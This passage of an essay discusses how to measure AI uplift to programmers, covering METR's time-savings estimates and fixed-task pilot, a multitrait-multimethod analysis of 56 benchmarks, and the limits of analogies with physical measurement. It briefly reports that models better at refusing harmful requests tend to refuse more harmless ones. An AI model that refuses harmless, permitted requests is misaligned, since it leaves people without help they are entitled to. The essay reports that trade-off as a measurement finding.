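METR has since tried other methods. In one, an AI model read 5,305 records of seven staff members' work with a coding agent and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without it. METR (2026) found time savings by a factor of 1.5 to 13, but regards these as a soft upper limit on the real gain because people use the agent where they expect it to help, and sometimes for work they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight pull requests, about three and a half were work that would have been skipped. Checking this method against a randomised trial would be another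 useful exchange of components, but nobody has done so yet.

Another approach is to give everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up. The design stops participants from choosing which tasks to submit, and nobody has to work without AI. Blinding could also be easier, because participants need not know which model they have. But the pilot compares two models on one task and does not measure the benefit of AI over no AI.

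### A test for fields without a strong theory

Psychologists rarely have a theory that predicts how two tests should be related. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a check that needs only correlations. A correlation is 1 if two sets of scores rise together along a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods, then see whether the trait or the method affects the scores more.

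One of their examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates rated each child's courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test was meant to measure the same traits:

| | Courtesy, classmates | Honesty, classmates | Courtesy, word test | Honesty, word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, classmates | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty, classmates | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy, word test | **0.13** | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
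| Honesty, word test | 0.06 | **0.12** | 0.27 | (0.38) |

The numbers in parentheses are *reliabilities*, which show how well each measure agrees with itself. The bold numbers are correlations between two measures of the same trait. They should be well above zero, which is called *convergent validity*, but here they are barely above it. They should also pass two tests of *discriminant validity*, which is a measure's ability to tell its trait from others. First, they should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, 0.14 and 0.06, but both are below 0.14. Second, they should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, 0.74 and 0.27, but they are well below both. (With three or more traits, the pattern of correlations between traits should also be similar for every method.) The classmates' ratings of courtesy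 and honesty agree with each other almost as well as each agrees with itself, so the children may have been rating how much they liked someone.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted this approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They dropped eight benchmarks with unusable rankings, then correlated how the rest ranked the models. Knowledge benchmarks agreed with reasoning benchmarks about as well as benchmarks within each category agreed with each other, so the two categories may not measure separate abilities. A shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept. One benchmark meant to detect social bias agreed better with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias. Its questions are about an ambiguous story, and the correct answer is "not answerable", so a model can fail through poor reasoning as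 well as prejudice.

Some distinctions did hold up. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless ones, as the designers of those benchmarks intended. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, which can make benchmarks agree regardless of what they are meant to measure. Their results still suggest that two coding benchmarks may agree partly because both use automatic tests. Such agreement is weak evidence of how much time a model saves.

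A serious limitation of the matrix is that correlations ignore constant errors. The ruler that always reads 1% low correlates perfectly with the correct one. Similarly, a matrix could show that benchmarks and trials rank models in the same order, but not whether AI cuts working time by 24% or raises it by 19%. Building one for this case would also require measured time savings for many models on at least two kinds of work, and METR's 2025 trial provides only one figure for one mixture of tools.

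### Where the comparison with physics fails

Physicists can calculate how much the frequencies of two caesium clocks at different temperatures should differ, but no accepted theory predicts how much time a programmer will save with a model that passes 75% of a benchmark. The important difference is that evaluators have no law for correcting a result when the prompt, the tasks or the people change. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) draws too sharp a contrast when it describes a capability as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. Measuring a length also requires a model of the ruler, and nobody observes temperature directly.

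In AI evaluation, the thing being measured also changes. NIST could ship the French torsion balance across the Atlantic and measure the same constant ten years later. An AI company can update or withdraw a model, after which outsiders can no longer repeat a test of the original. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, solves that problem for benchmarks but not for trials, because people change too. Developers in 2026 have different habits from those of early 2025, and Becker and colleagues mention that developers' skills without AI may weaken. A trial could then show a larger benefit from AI because the comparison group had become slower.

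A capability may not have a single value either, whereas Regnault could assume that a temperature did. AI may save hours on one task and waste them on the next, and an average hides this. The trial's data cannot even show how often AI helped. A physicist can put two thermometers in one bath, but a developer can't repeat a task as if for the first time. Each developer therefore did each task only once, with AI or without, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. *Counting the Bandages* calculates that AI could have helped on anywhere from 2.6% to 82.1% of the tasks.

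Finally, AI companies have a stake in the results. So did the laboratories that wanted the kilogram redefined, but they couldn't change the Planck constant, whereas a company can train its model for a particular test and decide what outsiders may publish. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment of its research to avoid helping other AI developers. That may be a good reason, but readers still can't check the redacted evidence. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so that readers can judge how much they are taking on trust.

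### Thermometry also began without a theory

One could reply that Regnault had no sound theory of heat when he chose the air thermometer, and that Thomson's absolute scale came later. Evaluators could likewise start by finding measurements that stay stable when irrelevant details change, and develop a theory afterward.

The reply is right that useful measurement doesn't have to wait for a theory. METR's fixed-task pilot and Desai and colleagues' matrix are reasonable ways to begin without one. But Regnault had advantages that most AI trials lack. Air and mercury didn't change between experiments, he could compare two instruments at the same temperature, and melting ice and boiling water gave everyone the same two fixed points. His central assumption, that a bath has only one temperature, was also correct.

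Thermometry is a favourable example because we already know it succeeded. Campbell and Fiske describe a less successful case that also began without a strong theory, a 1930s test of "social intelligence". Its parts agreed with each other no better than with a test of general mental alertness, so the results gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate ability.

"How much AI speeds up programmers" may be too broad a quantity to work as temperature did. The time that a specified group saves on a fixed set of tasks with a specified model is a better candidate. Evaluators could keep some models with published weights and some unpublished tasks as reference points for later trials. They would still need new participants for each trial, and would have to test whether those participants were comparable with earlier ones.
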